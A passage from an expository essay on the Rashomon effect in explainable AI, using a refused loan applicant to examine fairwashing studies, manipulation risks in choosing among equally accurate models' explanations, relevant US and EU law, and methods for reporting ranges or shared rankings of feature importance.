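*Explaining Explanations in AI* (Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter, 2019) draws on studies of conversation in which people who explain something also argue that the cause they name is true and relevant. It also cites Biran and McKeown's distinction between an explanation, which describes how a system arrived at its prediction, and a justification, which gives reasons to believe the prediction is correct. A list of Shapley values is only an explanation in this sense, but Alice seems likely to read it as both. Neither paper tested how refused applicants read such letters.

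The second step needs a qualification. If a hundred accurate models all predict that Alice will default, the bank has a good reason to refuse her, because the models have been accurate about people like her. This holds even if the bank doesn't know which model's explanation is right. But the letter suggests a different justification, for instance that her low savings show she won't repay, and the bank can't support that claim.

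### Is an accurate account of the model enough?

The obvious objection is that the bank used only this model. If the bank tells Alice exactly how the model reached its decision, it is hard to see why she should also hear about models that the bank rejected during development.

Hancox-Li accepts that experienced data scientists might find a full account of the rejected models excessive, but he calls it "a form of miseducation" to give people without this background a single explanation from one of a hundred equally good models. Mittelstadt and colleagues make a similar point about simplified models that imitate a black box. They compare these models to Newtonian physics, which works well for everyday engineering but breaks down at very large and very small scales. Experts can use such an approximation safely because they know its limits, but a lay reader may take it as a description of how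 the system works.

The reply shows that true sentences can add up to a misleading letter, but it should distinguish readers by what they already know and what they want to do with the explanation, rather than by whether they are experts. A data scientist who receives the bank's letter knows that other good models probably exist, but not what reasons they would have produced in her case. She won't be misled, but if she wants to know why people default, she will learn as little from the letter as Alice does. And Alice could learn about the other models from one extra sentence, saying that they predict equally well and would have produced different reasons.

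A review by Tim Miller of research in philosophy and psychology, cited by Mittelstadt and colleagues, found that people usually explain something by picking one or two of its many causes, and that listeners rarely expect more. Alice would hardly be surprised that the letter left things out, but she would probably be surprised by how the bank selected what to include. Someone explaining a decision normally picks the causes that are relevant to the listener, whereas the causes in Alice's letter may have depended on a random seed.

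The objection is right for some purposes. If Alice wants to check whether the bank used the wrong figure for her income, or to find out what would change its decision, she needs an accurate account of the model it used. Reasons from the discarded models would only distract her. Hancox-Li's argument applies when Alice draws conclusions about borrowers, or about how strong the case against her is.

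Even then, he thinks an account of the finished model leaves out how developers chose its inputs and rejected alternative models. People who don't understand those choices have little reason to trust the resulting explanation, so he wants accountability to cover the development process as well as the model.

### Choosing the explanation that looks best

The bank has so far been careless at worst, but when several explanations are equally good, an organisation has an incentive to present the ones that customers or regulators will find more acceptable. Hancox-Li calls this a moral hazard. With the recidivism data, for example, an organisation could pick a model in which race hardly matters. *Fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues, 2019) introduced the term "fairwashing" for the extreme case, which it defines as promoting the false perception that a model respects some ethical value, such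 as fairness.

The researchers tested whether unfair models have explanations that make them look fairer. One model predicted from US census records whether people earned more than $50,000 a year, and the other predicted reoffending from records that the news organisation ProPublica had collected in Florida. The researchers measured unfairness as the difference between two groups in how often the model gave a certain prediction. They then looked for short lists of rules that agreed with the model on most people but showed a much smaller difference between the groups.

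| | Income | Reoffending |
|---|---|---|
| Groups compared | men and women | by race |
| Difference in the model's predictions | 13 points | 17 points |
| Difference in the explanation's predictions | 5.8 points | 8.0 points |
| People on whom the two agree | 90.8% | 74.8% |

An auditing tool that ranks inputs by importance ranked being male second in the income model and last in its explanation. For the other model, race fell from fifth in the model to thirteenth in its explanation. Such explanations were even easier to find for single decisions. Aïvodji and colleagues examined 2,634 women whom the income model had turned down. For each woman, they found rules that gave the same answer as the model and showed no difference between men and women similar to her.

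The reoffending result is less worrying than it looks, because an explanation that gives a different answer from the model for one person in four describes the model poorly. The income result is harder to dismiss. In both cases, an auditor who could see the model's predictions would find the 13- or 17-point difference by counting, without any explanation. The danger is greatest for people who see only the explanation, like most applicants. The experiments had no human participants, so they show that flattering explanations exist, but not whether anybody would believe them.

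For *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) recruited 47 law students, all at least somewhat familiar with how judges decide on bail, and asked them which facts a model should and shouldn't use to predict whether a defendant would flee or commit another crime. Race and gender topped the list of facts it shouldn't use, while previous time in jail and previous failures to appear in court topped the list of facts it should. The researchers then built a model that used race and gender but ignored jail time and failures to appear. It was 83% accurate on held-back data from a set of about 32,000 real defendants.

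In the main study, 41 of the students each saw either the model itself or one of three explanations of it, assigned at random. They then said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What the student saw | Mentions race and gender | Mentions jail and missed court dates | Agreement with the model | Students who trusted the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | yes | no | 100% | 9.1% |
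| First explanation | yes | yes | 98.9% | 10% |
| Second explanation | no | no | 97.3% | 70% |
| Third explanation | no | yes | 98.2% | 88% |

Each row represents only about ten students, so one student's answer moves a percentage by about ten points. One or two students could account for the difference between 70% and 88%, but not for the much larger difference between the top two rows and the bottom two. The researchers had told everyone that the explanations showed only correlations, but this warning evidently didn't help. When the students gave reasons for their answers, they mostly mentioned whether race and gender appeared.

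These explanations are much closer to being equally good than those of Aïvodji and colleagues, since all three agree with the model on at least 97% of defendants. Lakkaraju and Bastani also proved that an explanation can agree with a model in every case and still leave out the input the model uses, if another input always moves with it. Income and spending would behave this way if their correlation were 1 instead of 0.95. A high fidelity score therefore doesn't show whether a model uses race.

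The students seem to have judged soundly given the information they had. Nearly all who could see that the model used race rejected it, and most who couldn't see this accepted it.

The remaining six students could explore several explanations of the same model, for example by asking how it treated defendants of different races. One of the six trusted the model, a share close to the 9.1% among students who saw the model itself. Because the model deserved distrust, the extra explanations seem to have helped, though six people are far too few to be sure. Hancox-Li reads the result as a sign that showing people several explanations may not increase trust much, because users largely distrusted the tool that displayed them. But Lakkaraju and Bastani's figure measures trust in the model, not in the tool.

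### Who gains from the choice

In *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023), Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou consider other reasons a company might pick one explanation over another. In the scenarios they focus on, the company has several technically correct explanations and knowingly picks the one that serves its own interests.

A company may choose an explanation that helps it avoid liability. A bank that favours one demographic group could tell a refused applicant that she would have got the loan with twice her income, even though belonging to the favoured group would also have been enough. A car manufacturer could choose to explain a crash by human error rather than by a flaw in the car's design.

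An organisation may also choose an explanation that promotes its beliefs. Suppose one that favours stricter immigration rules has a model that predicts how well immigrants will integrate. It could stress the role of language skills and employment and leave out government support. Goethals and colleagues worry that the public would take the explanation as an accurate picture of the world. This is the threat to objectivity that concerns Hancox-Li, but here the organisation creates it deliberately. In another scenario, a lender's model treats everyone alike, but the explanations discriminate. The lender suggests small, practical changes to the applicants it likes and tells the others that they would need to double their income or be a different age.

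Finally, organisations can make money from their choice of explanation. A recruiter could tell a rejected candidate that knowing Python would have got her an interview, and show her an advertisement for a Python course. If a lender's counterfactual explanation leads to a loan at a particular interest rate, the lender could choose the rate that earns it the most.

Goethals and colleagues present these as possibilities and document no cases of companies doing them. How likely they are depends on whose interests are at stake. They take the distinction between cooperative and adversarial settings from *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*. In a cooperative setting, such as a data scientist debugging her own company's model, having many explanations helps because she will pick the most useful one. The setting is adversarial when a bank faces an applicant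 who suspects discrimination, since the bank has a reason to pick the explanation that helps the applicant least. Some companies might also choose with good intentions, for instance to avoid reinforcing a stereotype, but Goethals and colleagues doubt that companies should choose without oversight.

The paper finds no manipulation problem for transparent models at present and recommends giving them more attention when the stakes are high. Hancox-Li thinks the problem moves to an earlier stage, because a bank can choose the transparent model whose explanation looks best. Both views have merit. With a transparent model, the bank can't give Alice and her neighbour different accounts of how the model works. And if it chooses a model that gives race no weight, race has no direct effect on its decisions, whereas the bail model kept using race regardless of the explanation given.

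Even so, other inputs may together act as a proxy for race, which a data scientist would suspect but Alice might not. People may also still take the model's disregard of race as a fact about the world. Choosing the fairest of several equally accurate models can be a good policy, and Freiesleben, Meding and König note in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* that researchers now widely discuss it. The bank would only have to say that it chose its model this way.

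*Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* proposes that regulators first require companies to disclose their explanation method and its settings. Later, governments would agree on which method to use in each situation, with input from the people affected, and independent auditors would check compliance. A fixed method would make it harder for a bank to choose whichever explanation suits it. It wouldn't help when the bank acts in good faith but several explanations are equally good, because Alice still wouldn't know that another reasonable method would have given her different reasons.

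### What the law requires

In the United States, a lender that refuses an application must give specific reasons, and saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score isn't enough. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official interpretation says that the lender must disclose the *principal* reasons. It sets no fixed number but says that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant.

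This duty covers the reasons for the lender's own decision, so the lender doesn't have to mention what another model would have produced. The advice about four reasons, though sensible for a letter, also discourages lenders from listing many alternatives. Ties within one model are a harder problem. If a lender's top three reasons change every time it runs SHAP, it can hardly be confident that any one list contains the principal reasons. It then has to deal with the instability to meet its existing duty, even if it never tells the applicant about the other lists.

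In the leading European Union case, a mobile operator refused a customer a €10-a-month phone contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her credit standing as insufficient (SCL, *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations*, 2025). An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) by not giving her "meaningful information about the logic involved", and a second court asked what the company had to do in practice.

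The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled in February 2025 that the company must describe the "procedure and principles actually applied" in a way that lets the person understand which of her personal data went into the decision. If the company thinks this would reveal a trade secret, it must tell an authority or court, which then weighs both sides' interests, according to MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025).

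The words "actually applied" seem to rule out a flattering explanation that leaves out data the model used, like the explanations in the bail study. But they also refer to the model the company used, rather than the ones it could have used. On this reading, the ruling requires only an accurate account of the actual model, which Hancox-Li argues is not enough.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers decisions that rely on certain high-risk AI systems, which generally include systems that assess people's creditworthiness. If such a decision significantly affects someone in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The article doesn't mention other models or other explanations either.

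So a lender could meet all three requirements by giving one accurate explanation without mentioning alternatives. A duty to disclose them may still exist elsewhere in the law, and Freiesleben, Meding and König think the GDPR contains one. Their argument starts from what applicants need in order to challenge a decision.

### What people can use to contest a decision

People who are refused a loan can accept the decision and try to change their circumstances, which researchers call *recourse*, or they can argue that it was wrong, which is *contesting* it. Freiesleben, Meding and König judge the bank's decision by the bank's own rule. Suppose the rule is to lend to anyone whose chance of repayment is above a certain threshold. They count the decision about Alice as wrong if her true chance of repayment, given the facts the model considers, is on the other side of the threshold from the model's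 estimate.

They argue that ordinary explanations can't show that a model's decision about a particular person is wrong. Suppose LIME reports that Alice would have been *more* likely to get the loan if she had asked for more money. If she is right that this is absurd, she has shown that the model's estimates are off for some applicants similar to her. But most models are wrong about some cases, and this one may still be right about Alice. The paper proves similar limits for counterfactual explanations and for a method that looks for facts sufficient to determine the model's decision. Both can reveal errors about applicants similar to Alice, but neither can show that the decision about her is wrong.

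Three other kinds of evidence do better:

- **Wrong data.** Alice could show that the bank recorded her income incorrectly and that the model would have approved her with the right figure. For this she needs to see her data and to try out other inputs.
- **Facts the model ignores.** A student accused of cheating can show her professor earlier drafts of her essay. Alice might similarly have evidence about her finances that the model has no input for.
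- **Disagreement among equally good models.** Another model that the bank could just as well have chosen might have approved her.

The paper quantifies the last of these. Suppose the bank repeated its procedure for choosing a model many times, with different random seeds and other equally defensible choices, and 70% of the resulting models refused Alice while 30% approved her. If she should be approved, 70% of the models are wrong about her, and if she should be refused, 30% are wrong, so the procedure gets her case wrong at least 30% of the time.

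The 30% is better understood as a measure of how much the outcome depended on choices the bank can't defend. It doesn't mean that her refusal has at least a 30% chance of being wrong, because if refusal is the right decision, only the approving models are mistaken. Working out the chance that her refusal is wrong would require knowing how likely approval was to be right in the first place. The outcome's dependence on those choices still seems a fair reason to ask for a review, unless the bank can show that its model is better than the others.

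Models can disagree about a decision, or they can agree on the decision but disagree about the reasons. Hancox-Li is mainly concerned with the second case, where Alice would probably have been refused anyway. The second case also seems much more common, since the models in Brunet and colleagues' experiments agreed far more about whom to accept than about the reasons. Most applicants given conflicting explanations therefore couldn't use the conflict to overturn a refusal. They would learn that the bank's reasons are weaker than they sound, but the refusal might be as well supported as before.

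The paper deliberately leaves out ethical grounds for contesting decisions, so explanations may also be more useful for that purpose than its title suggests. If an accurate explanation shows that a model uses race, a defendant can object to that even if the model's prediction about him is correct. Nearly all the law students who saw that the bail model used race refused to trust it. Fairwashing is harmful here because it removes the one piece of information a defendant needs to make this objection.

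Freiesleben, Meding and König base their legal argument on Article 22 of the GDPR, which gives people a right to contest decisions that computers make without human involvement. They argue that people can't use this right effectively unless they can get the evidence they need. An accompanying passage of the regulation also asks companies to use appropriate procedures to minimise errors. They conclude that companies should arguably tell people how far equally good models disagree about their case. This is their interpretation, and even if courts accepted it, it would cover conflicting decisions but not conflicting explanations.

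It would also be expensive, because the bank would have to train many models that each meet the same legal standards as the one it uses. Freiesleben, Meding and König reply that if a company can't support people who want to contest its decisions, perhaps it shouldn't automate them. They want the models in the comparison drawn at random and without regard to the applicant's data, so that the bank can't pick models that support its decision. But they assume that both sides want the correct decision, and they leave open who should supply the evidence if the bank doesn't want to find out that another of its models would have approved Alice.

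## Reporting a range of explanations instead of one

A bank that compares its good models can then report how much their explanations differ, report only what the explanations share, or look for reasons to rule out some of the models.

### Reporting the range

Model class reliance gives the lowest and highest importance an input has in any good model. It doesn't show whether most of the models lie near the top or the bottom, and a slightly different dataset can produce a very different range. Donnelly, Rudin and colleagues demonstrated this instability in *The Rashomon Importance Distribution* (2023), using 124 cases generated from a known rule. They made 500 new datasets by drawing 124 cases at random from the original ones, with repeats allowed. The number of good models varied from ten to over ten thousand across these datasets. For one input that the rule used, the importance ranged from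 −0.1 to 0.33 in one dataset and from 0.33 to 0.36 in another. A researcher with only the first dataset would think that a good model can ignore the input, even though every good model in the second relies on it.

Their method combines the resamples:

1. Resample the data B times.
2. For each resample, find every model in the chosen class whose error is within the tolerance of the best.
3. Calculate how important input j is in each of these models.
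4. For each resample, calculate the share of good models in which this importance is at most k, for every value of k.
5. Average the shares over the B resamples.

The result is a distribution of importance for each input. Researchers can report its average, its middle half, or the probability that the importance is above zero. Every resample has equal weight, however many good models it contains. Suppose a bank draws three:

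| Resample | Good models | Models that rely on savings | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 9 | 90% |
| 2 | 100 | 50 | 50% |
| 3 | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |

The method gives savings a 50% probability of mattering in a good model. If the bank had pooled all 1,110 models, the probability would have been 14%, almost entirely because of the third resample.

Donnelly and colleagues tested the method on four simulated datasets with known rules. It correctly separated the inputs in the rules from the irrelevant ones, but so did four older methods. In a harder test, they calculated an interval for each input from one dataset and checked whether it contained the input's true importance in 500 new datasets. It did 95% of the time, whereas each of the other methods compared almost always missed at least one input. The intervals were also more stable. For noisy data, their median overlap between datasets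 was 0.69 (1 means identical), compared with less than 0.55 for model class reliance and variable importance clouds.

They then used 14,614 infected cells from two donors to find out which genes are associated with high levels of HIV. A little-studied gene called LINC00486 ranked first, with a 78.4% probability of having an importance above zero. Nobody had linked it to HIV before, although it can activate a protein complex that regulates the virus. Model class reliance would not have identified the gene, because its range included zero in 96.2% of resamples. The two figures are compatible because almost every resample had some good model that did not use the gene, even though most good models did. Donnelly and colleagues describe their result as evidence that good models need the gene. This seems too strong, since over a fifth of the distribution lies at or below zero, but the result is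 a reason to study the gene in the laboratory.

The 78.4% is a share of models, not the probability that the gene affects HIV, so it depends on how researchers count the models. In the example with income and spending, counting the weights evenly from 0 to 1 gives a median reliance on income of 0.50. If the bank instead counts the same models evenly by the square of the weight, the median rises to about 0.99 for the same borrowers.

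To draw conclusions about the world, Donnelly and colleagues must also assume that models which predict nearly as well as the true process give each input nearly the same importance as that process does. In the two-input example, this is roughly true at a tolerance of 0.1%, but not at 2.5%, where some good models ignore income.

Some newer tools report simpler summaries. *From Sequential Nodes to GPU Batches* (2026) gives the share of near-optimal models that use each input. In a simulation with 1,000 strongly correlated inputs, it saved 1,000 near-optimal models. Input 599 appeared in place of input 600, and their similar importance scores suggested that either could replace the other. These shares can make interchangeable inputs look less important than they are. If half the good models use income and the other half use spending, each input has a share of only 50%, even though every good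 model needs one of them.

*Equally Good, Yet Different* (2026) describes a dashboard that shows one model's three most important inputs next to the three that most often rank highest across the set. A bank could use this to check whether the reasons in Alice's letter are typical of its good models. The comparison can't include some complex models, because the software behind the dashboard doesn't supply importances for them.

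### Reporting only what the models share

Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2023), in *Partial Order in Chaos*, report only the statements about inputs that hold in every good model. Suppose five equally accurate models give three inputs these importances:

| Model | Debt | Income | Savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.45 | 0.22 | 0.30 |
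| 5 | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.27 |

Debt ranks above both income and savings in all five models, so the bank reports these two comparisons. The order of income and savings differs between models, so the bank leaves that pair unranked. Mathematicians call a ranking with such gaps a *partial order*.

The partial order shows that debt ranks first in every model, which readers couldn't tell from the separate ranges because those for debt (0.30–0.60) and savings (0.15–0.35) overlap. The partial order also avoids an arbitrary decision about whether income or savings ranks higher. A majority vote would put income higher, because three of the five models do, but averaging would put savings higher (0.254 against 0.250).

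Laberge and colleagues applied the method to house prices, reoffending and income. Nobody knows the true ranking of the inputs in real data like these, so such applications can't show whether the reported comparisons are correct. A more recent simulation allows a small check. Li (2026), in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, generated 10,000 credit scores from a formula with four inputs, trained five types of model that all had low error, and calculated Shapley values for each:

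| Input | True formula | Random forest | Support vector machine | Multi-layer perceptron | Convolutional network | Recurrent network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inquiries | 37.5 | 35.8 | 35.6 | 36.5 | 37.8 | 41.8 |
| Credit history | 31.25 | 29.6 | 27.7 | 30.5 | 35.4 | 31.4 |
| Credit utilisation | 25 | 24 | 22.7 | 23.8 | 22.6 | 23.7 |
| Delinquencies | 24 | 22.4 | 22.9 | 23.4 | 25.4 | 22.1 |

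The four inputs form six pairs, and all five models rank five of those pairs in the same order. Inquiries rank above the other three inputs, and credit history ranks above delinquencies and utilisation. These five comparisons are correct. The models differ only in the order of delinquencies and utilisation, whose true values are almost equal. This is an easy case because the inputs are uncorrelated and the true formula is linear.

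Li uses the example to argue for a different remedy, in which language models write a set of explanations, make predictions from them and revise them until the predictions stop improving. The system then combines the set into one final explanation. Li reports more accurate predictions and better explanations on three business and medical tasks. But a reader of the final explanation may not see where the explanations in the set differed, and predictive accuracy isn't always enough to choose between them. The income-only and spending-only models, for example, predict equally well.

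A partial order becomes less informative as the set of models grows, because a single model that contradicts a comparison removes it. Laberge and colleagues point out that a large enough tolerance leaves nothing to report. Suppose the true weights in the two-input example were 0.6 for income and 0.4 for spending. With a tolerance of up to about 0.1%, every good model would rank income first. At 1%, the set would include models that rank spending first, and the bank could no longer report that income matters more, even though it does.

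Good models that rank features differently may still have something else in common. When income and spending have equal true weights, some good models rank income higher and others rank spending higher, but the bank could report that every good model depends on at least one of the two.

Sometimes the models agree on a decision but not on the reasons for it. Zuin and Veloso (2025), in *A 6 or a 9?*, group equally accurate models by their explanations, choose models whose explanations contrast, and let them vote. They treat a split vote as a warning that the new case may be unlike the training data. If models with contrasting explanations all refuse Alice, the decision to refuse her is better supported than if only one had, but their agreement doesn't support any one model's explanation.

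### Reducing the number of candidates

A bank can also rule out models that conflict with what its staff know. It can build a requirement into training, or find the good models first and then let a loan officer reject some. Heile, McTavish and colleagues (2026), in *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS*, see an advantage in the second approach, because people often have knowledge or preferences that are hard to write as a formula in advance.

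Whether this leads to a truer explanation depends on where the requirement comes from. Suppose the bank's training program always drops spending because it is strongly correlated with income. Every training run then produces the income-only model, and all the explanations agree, but they are misleading about borrowers because spending matters just as much. If the program instead gave both inputs equal weight, the explanations would also agree, and they would be right. The bank therefore can't tell from the agreement whether the explanations are right. It needs a reason for the requirement that doesn't come from the models, or new data on which the excluded models would make different predictions.

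The same question arises for language models. Madsen and colleagues trained Steerling-8B, a language model whose internal concepts come partly from a library fixed in advance. They built the library by extracting hundreds of millions of tags from millions of documents and merging them into over 33,000 concepts, then trained an annotator to label passages with these concepts. Steerling-8B has a layer for the concepts just before it scores possible words, and an additional part for whatever the library doesn't cover. Each word's score is exactly the sum of the contributions from this layer.

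Training also removes one source of ties between feature attributions, the choice of what to compare an input with. The model is trained to fill in masked words, so it learns a way to represent a missing word. Someone measuring how much a word contributed can use that representation as the baseline instead of inventing one.

Madsen and colleagues report that Steerling-8B comes within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of open models of similar size, which used 2 to 16 times as much computation. In experiments covering a thousandfold range of computation, the concept layer reduced performance only slightly, and the loss didn't grow as computation increased. The share of each prediction that went through the concepts rather than the remainder did grow. These are the developers' own results, on measures of interpretability that they chose.

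The library gives different models the same vocabulary of concepts, and each model uses those concepts in its calculations. A researcher can therefore strengthen or weaken a concept and see how the output changes. This is better evidence about the model than a label that someone attaches to a feature after training.

But someone else could merge the same tags into different concepts and perhaps train an equally good model with them. The two libraries of concepts would then be equally good, and the developers would have chosen between them before training began. Agreement between two models trained with the same library would be weak evidence that its concepts are the right ones, because both models had to use them. A concept that the model really uses can also mislead people about the world, for example if the training documents repeat a false belief about people in debt.

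### Using equally accurate models to test explanations

Equally accurate models can also help researchers test explanation methods. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb, 2026) borrows a software engineering technique for testing programs whose correct output is unknown. Testers check whether several of a program's outputs relate to each other as they should. For instance, a program that calculates averages should give the same answer when the numbers are reordered.

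They trained 85 models to predict Californian house prices and another 85 to predict the quality of red wines, and kept those with an error within 15% of the best. This left 16 models for houses and 27 for wines. They explained the models' predictions with SHAP and LIME, and changed one input at a time to check five relations. The table shows how often each relation failed:

| Expected relation | Houses, SHAP | Houses, LIME | Wines, SHAP | Wines, LIME |
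|---|---|---|---|---|
| The top-ranked input affects the prediction more than the bottom-ranked one | 6% | 6% | 26% | 20% |
| If two models have the same top input, changing it moves both predictions in the same direction | 1% | 2% | 14% | 14% |
| If their top inputs differ, each model is more sensitive to its own | 76% | 72% | 66% | too few cases |
| Inputs with almost no importance have almost no effect | 33% | 30% | 28% | 26% |
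| The effects of the top two inputs are in proportion to their importance | 51% | 33% | 70% | 69% |

When explanations ranked different inputs highest for two models, the models usually didn't differ in the expected way. That difference requires both models to meet a condition, so if a coin toss decided whether each model met it, the pair would fail about 75% of the time. Spieker and colleagues conclude that differences between explanations often come from the explanation method rather than the models.

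Such differences were also rare. SHAP gave different top inputs for 10–12% of pairs, and LIME for at most 3%. For the wines, LIME ranked the same input first for almost every model and case. That input may really dominate, or LIME may be missing differences between the models. The test can't show which. A bank that chose LIME because its explanations agreed might be choosing the less sensitive method.

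A correct explanation can also fail these tests. The earlier risk formula was 3 × (missed payments) + 1 × (debt in thousands of pounds). If absent inputs are drawn independently, an applicant with an average number of missed payments and £1,000 more debt than average has Shapley values of 0 for missed payments and 1 for debt, so debt ranks first. Yet one more missed payment would raise her risk by 3, and another £1,000 of debt would raise it by only 1. The explanation therefore violates the first relation, even though both values are exact. Spieker and colleagues accept that a violation doesn't necessarily mean the method is at fault, and they describe their tests as measuring consistency, not correctness.

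Changing one input at a time can also create unrealistic cases. Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, avoid this with AXE, a method that uses only real records. Suppose Alice's explanation names her savings and credit history as the most important inputs. AXE finds the people most similar to her on those two inputs alone and uses the model's decisions about them to predict its decision about her. It does the same for everyone else, using each person's own explanation, and the score is the share of decisions it predicts correctly.

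One test of AXE used a known form of fairwashing. The models use race or gender to decide about real people. On the artificial records that LIME or SHAP creates, they behave as if they used a harmless input, so the explanation names that input. In all ten set-ups, which used data on lending and crime, AXE gave a higher score to the explanation that named race or gender. For one lending model, the correct explanation scored 1.00 and the false one 0.68. Two older measures alter inputs and record how much the output changes. One failed in three of the ten set-ups and the other in seven.

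The test was fairly easy, because Rawal and colleagues wrote the competing explanations by hand and each named a single input. AXE also gives high scores to explanations whose inputs predict the model's decisions, even if the model doesn't use those inputs. Suppose a model approves everyone with an above-average income, and spending has a correlation of 0.95 with income. With enough records, spending alone would predict about 90% of the decisions correctly. If the correlation were 1, AXE would give the same score to an explanation that named spending as to one that named income.

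AXE can therefore credit an input that the model ignores, a weakness it shares with observational Shapley values. The metamorphic tests have the same weakness as interventional Shapley values, because they may rely on the model's behaviour in cases that never occur. Neither AXE nor the metamorphic tests check whether a pattern holds in the world, so an accurate explanation of the pneumonia model could pass both.

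### Where sets of models fall short

Any conclusion from a set of models depends on which models the researcher includes. *CASHomon Sets* (2026) compares a set that combines several types of model with one that contains only decision trees. In one task, the models in the mixed set agreed about the importance of each input. In the tree set, some models gave inputs negative importance, meaning that shuffling the input's values improved the predictions. Some of these trees predicted worse than a model that gives every case the same probability. A bank should at least compare its models with this kind of constant prediction before it treats every model in a set as a source of explanations.

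A smaller tolerance doesn't remove the dependence on the researcher's choices. *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025) argues that the reported explanation also depends on which training settings the researcher tries, and that earlier work on sets of models had not examined this. A range also covers only the choices that were varied to produce it. For instance, a range calculated from repeated SHAP runs on a single model leaves out all the other models.

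Finding all the good models also takes a lot of computation. In 2023, researchers could do this only for decision trees, linear models and close relatives of linear models. Heile and colleagues write that even small decision trees still require immense memory and computing time. Their program, PRAXIS, finds an approximate set with far less of both, and they report that it regularly recovers almost all of the full set. In *Practical and Efficient Rashomon Set Sampling for Model Interpretability*, Li, Barnard and Deng propose looking instead for a small number of good models with diverse attributions. Such a sample can show that explanations differ, but not how common each one is, because the method looks for variety. It also can't prove that all good models agree, because it may have missed one that doesn't.

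Even the complete set of models can't correct a fault in the data they were all trained on. If the pneumonia records left out intensive care, for example, the range for asthma could be narrow, even under resampling, and still be misleading. *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness* (2025) makes this criticism of earlier methods, including the Rashomon Importance Distribution, and proposes one that allows for variables missing from the data. That method still requires assumptions about how strongly the missing variables could matter, which the records alone can't confirm.

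At the other extreme, a range may be so wide that the bank can say nothing definite about an input. The bank would do better to fix the tolerance before looking at the explanations, because reducing it until a clear answer appears would be another way of picking the explanation it prefers. If the range is still too wide, the bank can tell Alice what would have changed its own model's decision, and add that equally accurate models give different reasons. She may then trust the bank less, just as most of the law students who could explore several explanations distrusted the bail model. But she has good grounds to doubt the reasons in the bank's letter if the bank can't tell which reasons are right.
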